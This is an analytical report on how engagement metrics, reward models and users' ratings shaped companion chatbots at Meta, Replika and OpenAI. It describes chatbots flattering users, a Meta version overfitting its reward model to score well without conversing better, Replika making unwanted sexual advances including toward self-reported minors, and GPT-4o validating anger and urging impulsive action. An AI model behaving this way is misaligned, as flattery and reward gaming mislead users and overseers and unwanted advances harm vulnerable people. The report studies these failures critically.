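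The characters come from AI Studio, a tool for creating a persona and sharing it on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger or the web. Meta developed the first seven versions before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and released eight more afterwards.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), people who worked on Meta's AI personas called "companionship" the dominant use, although product staff had tried to steer users towards holiday planning, sport and history homework. After Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained in 2023 that the team was being too cautious, the company exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. The amount of romance in the chat logs therefore reflects Meta's rules as well as its users' tastes.

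### From conversations to a new version

Each new version started from users' conversations with the previous one. Software removed conversations that failed privacy or safety checks and dropped near-duplicates. The team then used stratified sampling, which divides the data into categories and draws a chosen share from each, so that the mix of languages, regions, purposes and conversation lengths matched either the traffic or a target they had set. At least 10% of the sample had to be opening exchanges, and no single character could supply more than 3% of the conversations.

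Annotators saw a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and picked the more engaging one. Some compared replies in users' conversations, while others chatted with the character themselves and compared replies as they went. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases. The team removed pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not simply learn to score replies on those features.

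Meta trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the rankings and used their scores to train the chatbot in two stages. The first was rejection sampling, in which the chatbot learned to imitate the highest-scoring draft replies to recent user messages. The second was reinforcement learning. Meta then gave the new version to a random group of users for seven days and compared them with a group using the current version. Each group usually accounted for about 10% of traffic.

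### What Meta counted as success

Meta used two measures of engagement in these trials:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of the share of days on which they engaged

depth = total engagement in the group / number of users who engaged at all

Depth adds up engagement, such as the number of messages sent. Someone who chats on three of the seven days counts as 3/7 towards breadth, whether they send five messages or five hundred. If depth is measured in messages, sending five hundred counts a hundred times as much as sending five.

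The table shows the change in each measure for the eight versions released after launch, with approximate 95% margins of error. The last two columns give the reward model's win rate, which is how often it scored the new version's reply above the previous version's for the same message. One column uses messages from users and the other uses messages from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) | Win rate, user messages (%) | Win rate, internal messages (%) |
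|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| 9 (September 2024) | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 (September 2024) | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| 11 (October 2024) | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| 12 (November 2024) | +0.1 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| 14 (February 2025) | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
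| 15 (March 2025) | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The count of seven applies to each measure separately. Only six versions improved on both, because version 8 declined in breadth and version 12 declined in depth. In four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were statistically significant.

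Some of this rise came from pictures rather than better replies. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%, equal to that version's whole gain. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures without being asked, and the team credits this with much of the next rise.

As in Chai's trials, the averages do not show who benefited. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, ten heavy users chat five days a week and send 200 messages each, forty light users chat one day a week and send 10 each, and the other fifty never start. A new version then leads the heavy users to chat six days a week and send 250 messages each, but drives away ten of the light users. Breadth stays the same, because the heavy users' ten extra days replace the ten lost. Depth rises by 46%, from 48 messages to 70. This version would look like a success on Meta's two measures, even though a quarter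 of the light users had left.

Nothing suggests that this happened at Meta. But depth rose about nine times as much as breadth in version 13, so the gain probably came largely from people talking more on the days they used the app. Nie and colleagues don't break the results down by how much people had chatted before the trial, so it's unclear whether light users gained too. The trial was also short, at one week, and at Chai the reward that lengthened conversations most did least for retention after a month.

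### Low scores and romantic prompts

Developers often concentrate reinforcement learning on the messages a chatbot handles worst. A common way to find them is to have the chatbot draft several replies to each message and pick the messages whose drafts have the lowest average score. When Meta tried this, the share of role-play and romantic prompts was four times as large in the training prompts as in the traffic.

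The lower scores for romantic replies don't necessarily mean the replies were worse. Longer conversations received lower scores whatever the quality of the replies, and the romantic and role-play conversations were presumably among the longest. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same message, so training does nothing to make scores comparable across conversations.

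For instance, four drafts answering a newcomer's greeting might score between 1.8 and 2.4, while four drafts late in a long romance might score between −1.1 and −0.9. Choosing the conversation with the lowest average score would select the romance, although its drafts are almost equally good. The chatbot can learn more from the greeting because those drafts vary more in quality.

To solve this, Meta calculated the variance of the scores among each message's drafts and gave priority to messages with high variance. Adding a constant to every score in a conversation leaves the variance unchanged, so the low scores of long conversations no longer affect which messages get priority.

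Selecting prompts for high variance could still favour some uses over others. If drafts in romantic conversations range from tender to absurd while drafts about sport are all passable, romance will be over-represented again, though for a better reason. Nie and colleagues do not publish the share of romantic prompts after the change. Elsewhere they describe choosing prompts with low scores or high variance, so Meta may still be using the older method in part.

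This error would have shifted training towards romance without any extra romantic users or ratings. It also shows why a balanced sample of conversations isn't enough if a later step selects from it by score.

### What a thumbs-up measured

Meta also trained smaller models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a "love" emoji, write feedback, or send another message within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the chat broadly matched the annotator-based reward model on which versions were better. The team still decided that users' reactions were unsafe to train on directly, and gave four reasons.

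The ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If, for example, users gave a thumbs-up to 6% of replies in romantic role-play and 2% of replies with pictures, a model could predict the labels fairly well by recognising the use and ignoring the reply. Nie and colleagues observed reward models taking this kind of shortcut, but they do not publish the ratios or say which uses had the higher ones.

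Like the mistake that Chai's data could produce, this shortcut matters only when the drafts for one message suit different uses. In this invented example, if someone mentions a dull meeting at work and one draft flirts, that draft would score higher even if the user had no interest in flirting.

The timing of feedback also caused problems. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night. The thumbs-up may have been for the whole conversation, but training applied it to the last reply, and the model learned to favour flattery, a problem OpenAI had already found in ChatGPT. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to a full answer rather than to the clarifying question before it. A model trained on those reactions favours long answers over short questions. With the user whose sister forgot her birthday, such a model would be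 less likely to ask whether she wanted to talk about it.

The reward models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages. If a user was already happy, the next reply scored well almost regardless of its content.

Meta therefore used only two of these predictions, for thumbs-up and for continuing the chat, and only as extra scores when ranking drafts to use as training examples. This limits the damage from a flawed score, which can only affect the choice among a handful of replies that Meta's models were already likely to write. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps changing the chatbot in whatever direction raises the score, so the chatbot can learn to use compliments and goodbyes to score higher. Some bias still gets through when Meta ranks drafts, because the chosen drafts become examples for the next version.

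The two predictions may also partly offset each other. Users tend to give goodbyes a thumbs-up, but few send another message afterwards. Nie and colleagues did not test whether combining them gives goodbyes a fair score.

### English replies to Hindi speakers

Hindi speakers are the clearest case of one group getting worse service. Meta's characters sometimes answered them in English or added unrequested English translations. On a test set of difficult cases, replies were in the wrong language 75% of the time and contained unwanted translations 64.4% of the time.

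The reward model was part of the cause because it favoured English replies even in Hindi conversations. Nie and colleagues do not explain this preference. The annotators may have compared few Hindi replies, or some may have read English more easily. The team collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and trained the chatbot on examples based on failures in live traffic. Wrong-language replies on the difficult set fell to 1.5% and unwanted translations to 1.1%.

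Results on Meta's regular language tests improved less. Version 13 matched the user's language in 62% of Hindi tests, and version 15 did so in 86%. For Hindi written in Latin letters, the rate rose from 45% to 87%, and for Spanish it rose from 58% to 98%. Some mismatches may be harmless because many people in India mix Hindi and English, but that would hardly explain the early Spanish results.

Version 13 also had the largest gain in depth of any version, so an overall average can rise by 19% while a model still answers many Spanish and Hindi speakers in the wrong language. Version 13 may have served these speakers better than version 12 did, but no language results have been published for earlier versions.

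Meta could fix the language mismatch because it could detect it. The text shows which language the user writes in, mismatched replies are easy to count, and most Hindi speakers clearly want replies in Hindi. It is much harder to detect when a companion flirts with people who came for casual chat, because the text may not show why they came and there is no agreed right answer to compare the reply with.

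Language was also one of the categories in Meta's stratified sampling. If that rule was already in force, having the right share of Hindi conversations didn't ensure that the reward model scored Hindi replies accurately. The chatbot trains on the sampled conversations, but the annotators' choices determine what it learns from them.

### The failure of version 12

The reward model rated version 12's replies to users' messages above version 11's in 70.7% of cases, the highest rate Meta recorded. But when real users tried version 12, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed.

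Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those annotators have compared. As reinforcement learning changes the chatbot, it can start producing replies unlike any that annotators have compared, and some of them will get high scores by mistake. Further training then makes those replies more common, because it reinforces high-scoring replies whether or not the scores are deserved.

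On the internal messages, the reward model rated version 12 above the old model in only 43.7% of cases, so the new model was worse by the same kind of score. This suggests that version 12 had learned what scored well in the user conversations Meta trained on, but had not learned to converse better.

The team also noticed version 12's "aggressive emoji usage" and changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it. But in the team's version-by-version results, emojis appeared in 16.7% of replies to internal messages, barely up from 15.9%. The excess may have been in the number of emojis per reply or in users' conversations. Correcting the reward model alone might not have solved the problem. When the team hid all emojis from the reward model in a separate experiment, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chatbot copied the style of earlier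 messages in the conversation. Meta now cleans up the training prompts as well.

Meta also responded by aiming to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%, so that no version moves too far from replies that annotators have judged. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to this, but version 14 reached 68.1% on users' messages and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded 65% and did well. Because only one version failed, the exact ceiling is close to a guess. The gap between the two win rates separates version 12 from the others much better, at 27 percentage points compared with 11 for the next largest.

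The same failure could happen with perfectly representative users, so none of this shows that a skewed user base caused it. But Meta caught it because the average user talked less. If a version had overfitted in a way that bothered only a small group, overall depth might not have fallen.

### Whose conversations and whose judgements

Using annotators partly shields the model from the skew in users' ratings. A heavy user who gives every reply a thumbs-up has little direct influence on what counts as a good reply. Users still influence the model by supplying the conversations that annotators judge and that the chatbot is trained on.

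The cap of 3% per character limits one source of imbalance. If a popular AI girlfriend accounted for 15% of conversations, Meta would cut its share to 3%, but ten similar characters could still supply 30%. Meta lists no per-user limit among its main constraints, so a person who talks to several characters every day could contribute far more than someone who tried one once. Removing near-duplicates should help a little if heavy users repeat themselves.

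The 10% minimum for opening exchanges gives some weight to first impressions, which would otherwise disappear among long conversations. But regular users also start new chats, so the minimum doesn't reserve 10% for newcomers.

Stratified sampling can correct a skew or preserve it, depending on the target mix. If 70% of Meta's traffic is companionship, a sample that matches the traffic will also be 70% companionship, and the chatbot will train on that mix. Almost none of the sample will come from people who tried a character once and disliked it. Meta could choose a different target, and the paper mentions "pre-specified target levels", but it does not give the levels or the categories they applied to.

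The company also had a commercial reason to train on data from its current users. It trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and one on prompts from older versions. The copy trained on the latest traffic achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The reward models also became less accurate within a month. One trained on comparisons up to October 2024 agreed with annotators 72% of the time on the October batch but only 56% on the November batch, where guessing would score 50%. If accuracy falls that much when conversations change over a month, there is little reason to expect the scores to be accurate for people who have never used the product.

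Little is known about the annotators. Nie and colleagues mention trained annotators and "data vendors", but not their number, countries, ages or genders. Some evidence comes from *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025), which relays a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with four contract workers. Meta hired these workers through Alignerr and Outlier, two companies that recruit people to train AI. The workers described users talking to Meta's AI as they would to friends or romantic partners. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* links Alignerr to a project to have AI Studio's characters contact users first. Neither article mentions CharacterFlywheel, so these workers may not have ranked its replies.

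Annotators had to guess what would engage users they knew only from transcripts. They may have guessed well, since engagement mostly rose. But if the annotators shared a background or a distaste for romance, the model could learn their preferences instead of the heaviest users' and still be no closer to what the wider public prefers.

In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from about 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but made almost no difference when the test used one annotator's answer chosen at random. Nie and colleagues regard the disagreement as noise. Much of it probably is, but if people who like romance choose differently from people who don't, some of the disagreement is information a companion company needs. Keeping the disputed pairs in training did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the unanimous ones.

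### Age, gender and welfare

Nie and colleagues give no figures on users' ages or genders. The Pew survey described earlier found that slightly more women than men use Meta AI, but Meta AI is a general assistant, and its users may be quite different from people who chat with AI characters such as an invented boyfriend or a celebrity.

Age is the more serious omission. A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the company's generative AI features were open to anyone aged 13 or over. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg agreed only in late 2024 to bar registered teenage accounts from characters made by other users. By then Meta had released several versions of the model trained partly on public traffic. The paper describes filters for privacy and safety but doesn't mention removing minors' conversations, so teenagers may have helped shape a model that adults used for romance.

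Meta had at least some of the data needed to check. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) describes technology that identifies suspected teenagers even when they claim to be adults. It also reported in October 2025 that teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education and sport. In a January 2026 update, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its characters while it built a new version. The suspension changes who supplies the traffic, so a sample that matches the traffic will also change.

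The paper also doesn't measure whether users were better off. It describes the product as serving "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but the trials counted days and engagement. Other tests measured qualities of the replies, not how the people reading them felt. For example, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. If a lonely person doubled their messages in a week, depth would rise by the same amount whether the character had comforted them or kept them from calling a friend.

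Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports on internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit. Some safety staff objected to building chatbots for companionship at all, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the chatbots. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents. Testing whether Clegg was right would have required counting conversations by age and purpose. Meta already sorted its training data by purpose, but it has not published the share for each purpose for users of any age.

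## Replika: romantic and non-romantic users of one model

Meta has published too little about why people talk to its characters to show whether users who want romance affect how the characters respond to everyone else. Replika, made by the American company Luka, offers better evidence. Its users can choose a friend, a romantic partner, a sibling or a mentor as their companion, and Luka was training on their votes by 2021. In an early 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, Replika's founder estimated that perhaps 40% of users, mostly men, wanted a romantic partner.

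Hundreds of people have complained in app-store reviews that Replika made unwanted sexual advances. Romantic users' votes could have caused the advances, but so could several other things, and Luka has not published the records that would show the cause.

### How votes reached the models

The most detailed account is *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), a 2021 talk in which Fedorenko, one of Replika's engineers, described replacing OpenAI's GPT-3 with the company's own model. GPT-3 cost money and came with terms of use, and the engineers could not experiment on it directly, so they trained GPT-2, a smaller open model, on Twitter conversations. They compared versions by the share of users' votes that were upvotes, which was somewhere between 65% and 85% on the charts Fedorenko showed.

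To raise that share, the team trained GPT-2 to imitate the old GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted. This resembles the rejection sampling described earlier, with users' votes in place of a reward model's scores. Fedorenko reported that the resulting model was better than GPT-3.

Under this method, a downvote only removes one example from the training data and does not teach the model to avoid similar replies. Suppose 20% of the replies that receive votes are flirtatious, and users upvote 80% of the rest. Romance seekers upvote 95% of the flirtatious replies they vote on, and other users upvote 30%. If each group casts half of the votes on flirtatious replies, those replies will make up 16% of the training examples. If romance seekers cast 90% of those votes, the share will rise to 22%, even though the other users dislike flirtatious replies as much as before.

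Training on upvotes makes a model flirt more only if users upvote flirtatious replies more often than others, which depends on who votes. Luka could easily have measured this difference in upvote rates, but has never published it.

Fedorenko also said the model's input included at most 100 tokens of a conversation, or about 75 words, so it could not have included a refusal from ten minutes earlier unless another part of the app passed it on. The model generated ten candidate replies to each message, but his slides don't explain how the app chose among them.

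Replika still used votes two years later. In *Creating a safe Replika experience*, an undated post that appears to be from 2023, the company explained that it used votes to fine-tune its language model and flags such as "offensive" and "meaningless" to compare versions. It admitted that upvotes can favour likability over accuracy, because users upvote replies that agree with them.

Luka gave more detail in letters to Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, which quotes them in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). In May 2023, Luka listed three kinds of data that it used to develop its model: reactions to messages, users' answers when the app asked how a conversation made them feel, and short snippets of conversation that gave the reactions some context. It removed names and other identifiers from the snippets and shuffled them.

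Shuffling helps protect privacy, but it could also make a skew harder to correct. Once a vote is no longer linked to a user, the company cannot limit how much one person contributes. It could still give more weight to votes from people who want a friend if it stored each user's relationship setting with the snippet, but Luka's account doesn't mention this.

These accounts may not describe how Replika works now. In Pioneers of AI's *Replika is building your next friend*, an interview from about late 2024, Kuyda said the company does not train on users' conversations, though it keeps updating its models in response to their feedback. Either the practice had changed since 2023 or she did not count anonymised snippets as conversations. According to TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), Replika was using open models such as Meta's Llama by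 May 2025, so how its companions behave now depends partly on another company's training.

### What reviewers described

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US version of the Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, then used software to keep only those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240 of them, leaving 800.

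The table shows what the 800 reviews described. A review could count in more than one row.

| Complaint | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advances continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| The chatbot sent or asked for unwanted photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Downvotes, stop commands or relationship settings failed | 85 | 10.6% |
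| Advances began very early | 79 | 9.9% |
| Role-play became uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

The 800 complaints are 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all reviews collected. Neither figure measures how many users had this experience, because most people never review an app. The count probably also misses some complaints in the collected reviews, because the team checked the complaints GPT-3.5 found but not the 34,000 reviews it did not flag. The team had already removed reviews longer than 68 tokens, which might have held the most detail.

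In 39 of the reviews, people were disappointed because they had wanted a platonic companion. "I wanted a friend, not a romance", one wrote. Another had chosen the brother setting to avoid advances, and received them anyway. In another 24 reviews, the chatbot's sexual behaviour got in the way when users wanted support. Some long-standing users remembered an earlier Replika that had listened to them when nobody else would. The true number of people who wanted friendship may be much higher, because two-fifths of the reviews were too short to show what the person had wanted.

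Some people who had chosen a romantic partner complained too. One had paid for that setting and found the companion's role-play aggressive. People looking for romance also differ over how soon it should start and how sexual it should be, so a relationship setting is only a rough guide to what someone wants.

In 21 reviews, users said they were minors. One, in elementary school, objected to the chatbot's flirting, and others reported that the flirting continued after they told it their age. Namvarpour and colleagues could not verify anyone's age, but children could certainly have signed up. Luka told the Italian authority that its app already turned away under-18s before February 2023, but the authority found that it asked only for a name, an email address and a gender.

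Several reviewers had downvoted the advances repeatedly and seen no change. This would be expected if Replika was still training as Fedorenko described, because each downvote would be one of millions of votes affecting the next version of the model and would not change the next message.

### Why Replika flirted with people who wanted a friend

Namvarpour and colleagues think skewed feedback may be part of the problem. They cite research that Replika's main users were young men, and argue that training on those users' feedback could produce a chatbot that serves other people badly. One reviewer had a similar theory, that "people have changed this AI into a big pervert". The researchers could not test the idea because the reviews don't include reviewers' ages or genders, and they had no access to votes.

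The timing shows that votes cannot explain all the complaints about sexual behaviour. These began with the app's release in 2017, when Replika relied heavily on scripts and stored responses. It did not use GPT-2 to generate replies until March 2020. Complaints became more common after the switch, but the company was also gaining users, changing models and using fewer scripts at the time, so it is unclear which change caused the increase.

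The text that the model first learned from could by itself explain clumsy, badly timed advances. People flirt on Twitter, and a model trained on Twitter conversations may flirt with a stranger, particularly if it can read only the last 75 words of the chat. This explanation fits less well with complaints that the companion steered every conversation towards sex, unless the model was copying its own earlier messages in the same chat.

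Sales prompts best explain some of the complaints. Reviewers described receiving a blurred but recognisably sexual photo, followed by an offer to unblur it for subscribers. One got this on the seventh message, from a companion whose messages claimed it had missed them. Training a language model on votes does not produce a payment screen, so Luka's staff must have built at least that part. Of the 483 reviews with enough detail to classify, 93 (19%) described advances of this kind.

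Luka had a financial reason to promote romance to users who hadn't asked for it. According to EncycloReader, a mirror of Wikipedia, Replika is free as a friend, but Luka charges for the partner, spouse, sibling and mentor settings, and 60% of paying users said they had a romantic relationship with it. But sales prompts cannot explain why people who had already paid for a sibling or a mentor also received advances.

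Those prices also complicate the explanation based on votes, because users who want romance but won't pay for it have to use the friend setting. If they upvote flirtatious replies, a model could learn that people on the friend setting like flirting, even if it has the correct setting for each user.

Deliberate design explains why Replika's avatars sent photos at all. They began sending selfies around September 2022, but at first only female avatars sent erotic ones. Male avatars began sending them that December, when complaints peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews. (Namvarpour and colleagues print the date as December 2023, but their data end two months before that.) The selfies made the problem worse but did not start it, since Fortune (2022) had already reported on overly flirtatious Replikas in March of that year.

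Kuyda told Pioneers of AI that she never expected users to fall in love with Replika. But in New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* she said, "We wanted to build Her", referring to the film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant. She may have been thinking more of the assistant than the love affair, but by summer 2024 the company was running advertisements that promoted flirting and provocative selfies.

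Design can produce the same impression as training. Rana el Kaliouby, who hosts Pioneers of AI, tried to make a friend modelled on Nancy Drew, the fictional girl detective. The app gave her a blonde avatar in a red swimsuit, and the avatar soon sent a voice note about how intimate their conversation felt. Votes on messages may have influenced the voice note, but a designer chose the swimsuit.

All four causes probably contributed. The evidence is strongest for sales prompts and selfies, because reviewers described features that someone had to build. There is a documented way that romantic users' votes could have affected everyone else, but no measurement of whether they did.

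Luka could use its own records to test whether training on user votes made Replika flirt more. It could compare a version of the model from before any training on votes with one from after, switching off scripts, photos and filters and having both answer the same messages from people who wanted a friend. If the two flirted equally often, the votes were not the cause. If the later version flirted more, Luka could repeat the training without romantic users' votes and see whether the difference disappeared. It would have to identify those users by asking what they wanted, since the friend setting includes people who wanted romance but would not pay for it. Luka could also check its logs to see how many unwanted advances came from scripts, and whether the advances stopped once a user subscribed.

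### The removal of erotic role-play

On 2 February 2023 the Italian authority ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka blocked the app there and restricted erotic role-play for users elsewhere that month. Namvarpour and colleagues describe the restriction as a response to the Italian order and hostile press coverage. In her interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kuyda presented it as part of an effort to keep Replika at a PG-13 level.

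Complaints about harassment then fell sharply. The drop doesn't show where the advances had come from, because a filter can block a flirtatious message whether the model learned it from votes or Twitter or took it from a script. Some of the fall could also be due to a change in who was writing reviews. Complaints were measured as a share of all reviews, so a wave of angry reviews about the removal would have lowered that share even if the number of people complaining of harassment had stayed the same.

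Replika's safety updates outraged many of its most devoted users. Kuyda told Pioneers of AI that some of the updates had been "a little bit too robust" and that users felt they had lost a partner overnight. She spoke to hundreds of them by phone.

By 31 March 2023, Luka had partly reversed the decision. It told the Italian authority that sexual conversations were available to people who had been active users on 1 February, the day before the order, but not to new users.

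Replika is a documented case of early users' expectations outlasting a change in the product. Luka gave people who had started using the app earlier what they were used to, and training played no part in this. In April 2023, two people who wanted the same thing from Replika could get different answers because one had signed up in January and the other in March.

The rule also worked against the spillover that reviewers had complained about, because it preserved the older users' norms for those users alone. That separation would be incomplete if Luka kept using votes from sexual conversations to train the models that newcomers talked to. The company has not said whether it did.

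Luka later extended the same idea to whole models. Kuyda described a version history that lets people return to the model they had when they signed up, even if a newer one is more capable. This may spare users a good deal of distress, but an old model's tendencies, whatever their source, can then persist for as long as the company offers it.

### Regulation since 2023

Early users in Italy did not get their old Replika back. Luka promised in June 2023 that the app would reopen there with a free version and a paid romantic version, neither with sexual content. Later that month the authority agreed to suspend its order if Luka met six conditions, mostly about privacy notices and age checks. One condition required Luka to plan a way for users to flag inappropriate replies so that the chatbot would not repeat them. Luka said in July that it had built this. However, users had already been able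 to downvote replies for years, and some had found downvoting useless against unwanted advances.

Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), a press release from 19 May, announced that the authority had fined Luka €5 million. The authority found that, as of 2 February 2023, Luka had no proper legal basis for its use of personal data, an inadequate privacy policy and no way of checking users' ages. It also found that the age checks introduced since then were deficient. Luka had appealed, and the case was pending at the time. In July 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that the same authority had fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly over its protection of minors.

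The Replika fine was for breaches of data protection law, and the authority did not rule on whether romantic users' votes had changed the chatbot's behaviour towards others. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka trains its models, asking what categories of data the company uses, how it assesses risks during training, and whether it makes the data anonymous. The answers might show whether votes are still linked to any record of what kind of relationship the voter wanted.

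## OpenAI's GPT-4o: thumbs-up ratings and attached users

OpenAI has disclosed more about how ratings affected ChatGPT than Luka has about Replika. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too heavily. OpenAI later named thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several likely causes. Many users had also grown attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored the model after they protested its removal that August.

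### The April 2025 update

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

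The April update changed how the model used people's feedback, its memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it concluded that the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy here means excessive flattery or agreement. Ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

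Changes that look harmless on their own can add up. Suppose the combined reward signals score a frank reply 5 points above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the scores 2 points towards the flattering reply. With all three changes, the flattering reply wins by 1 point. A company that tested each change separately would miss this, because the frank reply would still lead by 3 points in every test.

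OpenAI called this its early assessment and blamed the combination of changes, not the ratings alone. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish how much any change contributed or say what the primary signal was, so outsiders can't tell whether the update would have been sycophantic without the ratings.

Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It might have told the user whose sister forgot her birthday that she was right to be furious and should stop speaking to her sister.

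### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline tests, which check a model on prepared questions before release, generally had good results. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing model. The trial measured thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use, so the company was partly judging the update by the kind of reaction the model had been trained to produce. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

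Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

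OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models early. Their testing could catch problems that staff miss, but volunteers are probably keener on the chatbot than most users, so their reactions may be skewed too.

### How much the ratings explain

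OpenAI did not attribute the failure to any demographic group, and neither of its two post-mortems breaks down the ratings by age, gender or reason for using ChatGPT. The failure can also be explained without skewed feedback. If most people enjoy a compliment when they receive it, even a representative set of ratings would reward flattery. Meta similarly found that users gave a thumbs-up to characters' thanks and goodbyes.

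In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also acknowledged that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and said users would get several to choose from. Having a choice helps when people want different things, but it doesn't make a thumbs-up a better guide to what is good for them.

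OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and it admitted that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. A model that agrees too readily does more harm when a user asks whether to leave a marriage than when they ask how to format a spreadsheet.

Later research suggests that user preferences are not the main source of sycophancy in general. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, measuring how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, echoed a user's opinions, or was too accommodating towards people seeking advice. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average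 of 4.2 percentage points.

In one of the models, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 80% to 82% during preference training, then to 94% by the end of a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should also look at the example conversations they use earlier in training.

These were small models trained on fixed datasets, so the results don't show what live ratings did to GPT-4o. The early stages of training also can't easily explain why a model in use for almost a year suddenly became much more flattering. The results do suggest that the rollback reduced the model's sycophancy but didn't eliminate it.

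### Withdrawal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). Users objected on social media under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored the model, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

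The protesters missed the GPT-4o they had used before and after the April update, not the update itself, which had been available for less than a week. Even without the update, GPT-4o had a reputation for trying to please, and OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance.

In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. People who had kept using GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore be switched away from it during the conversations they wanted it for.

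OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder personality (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

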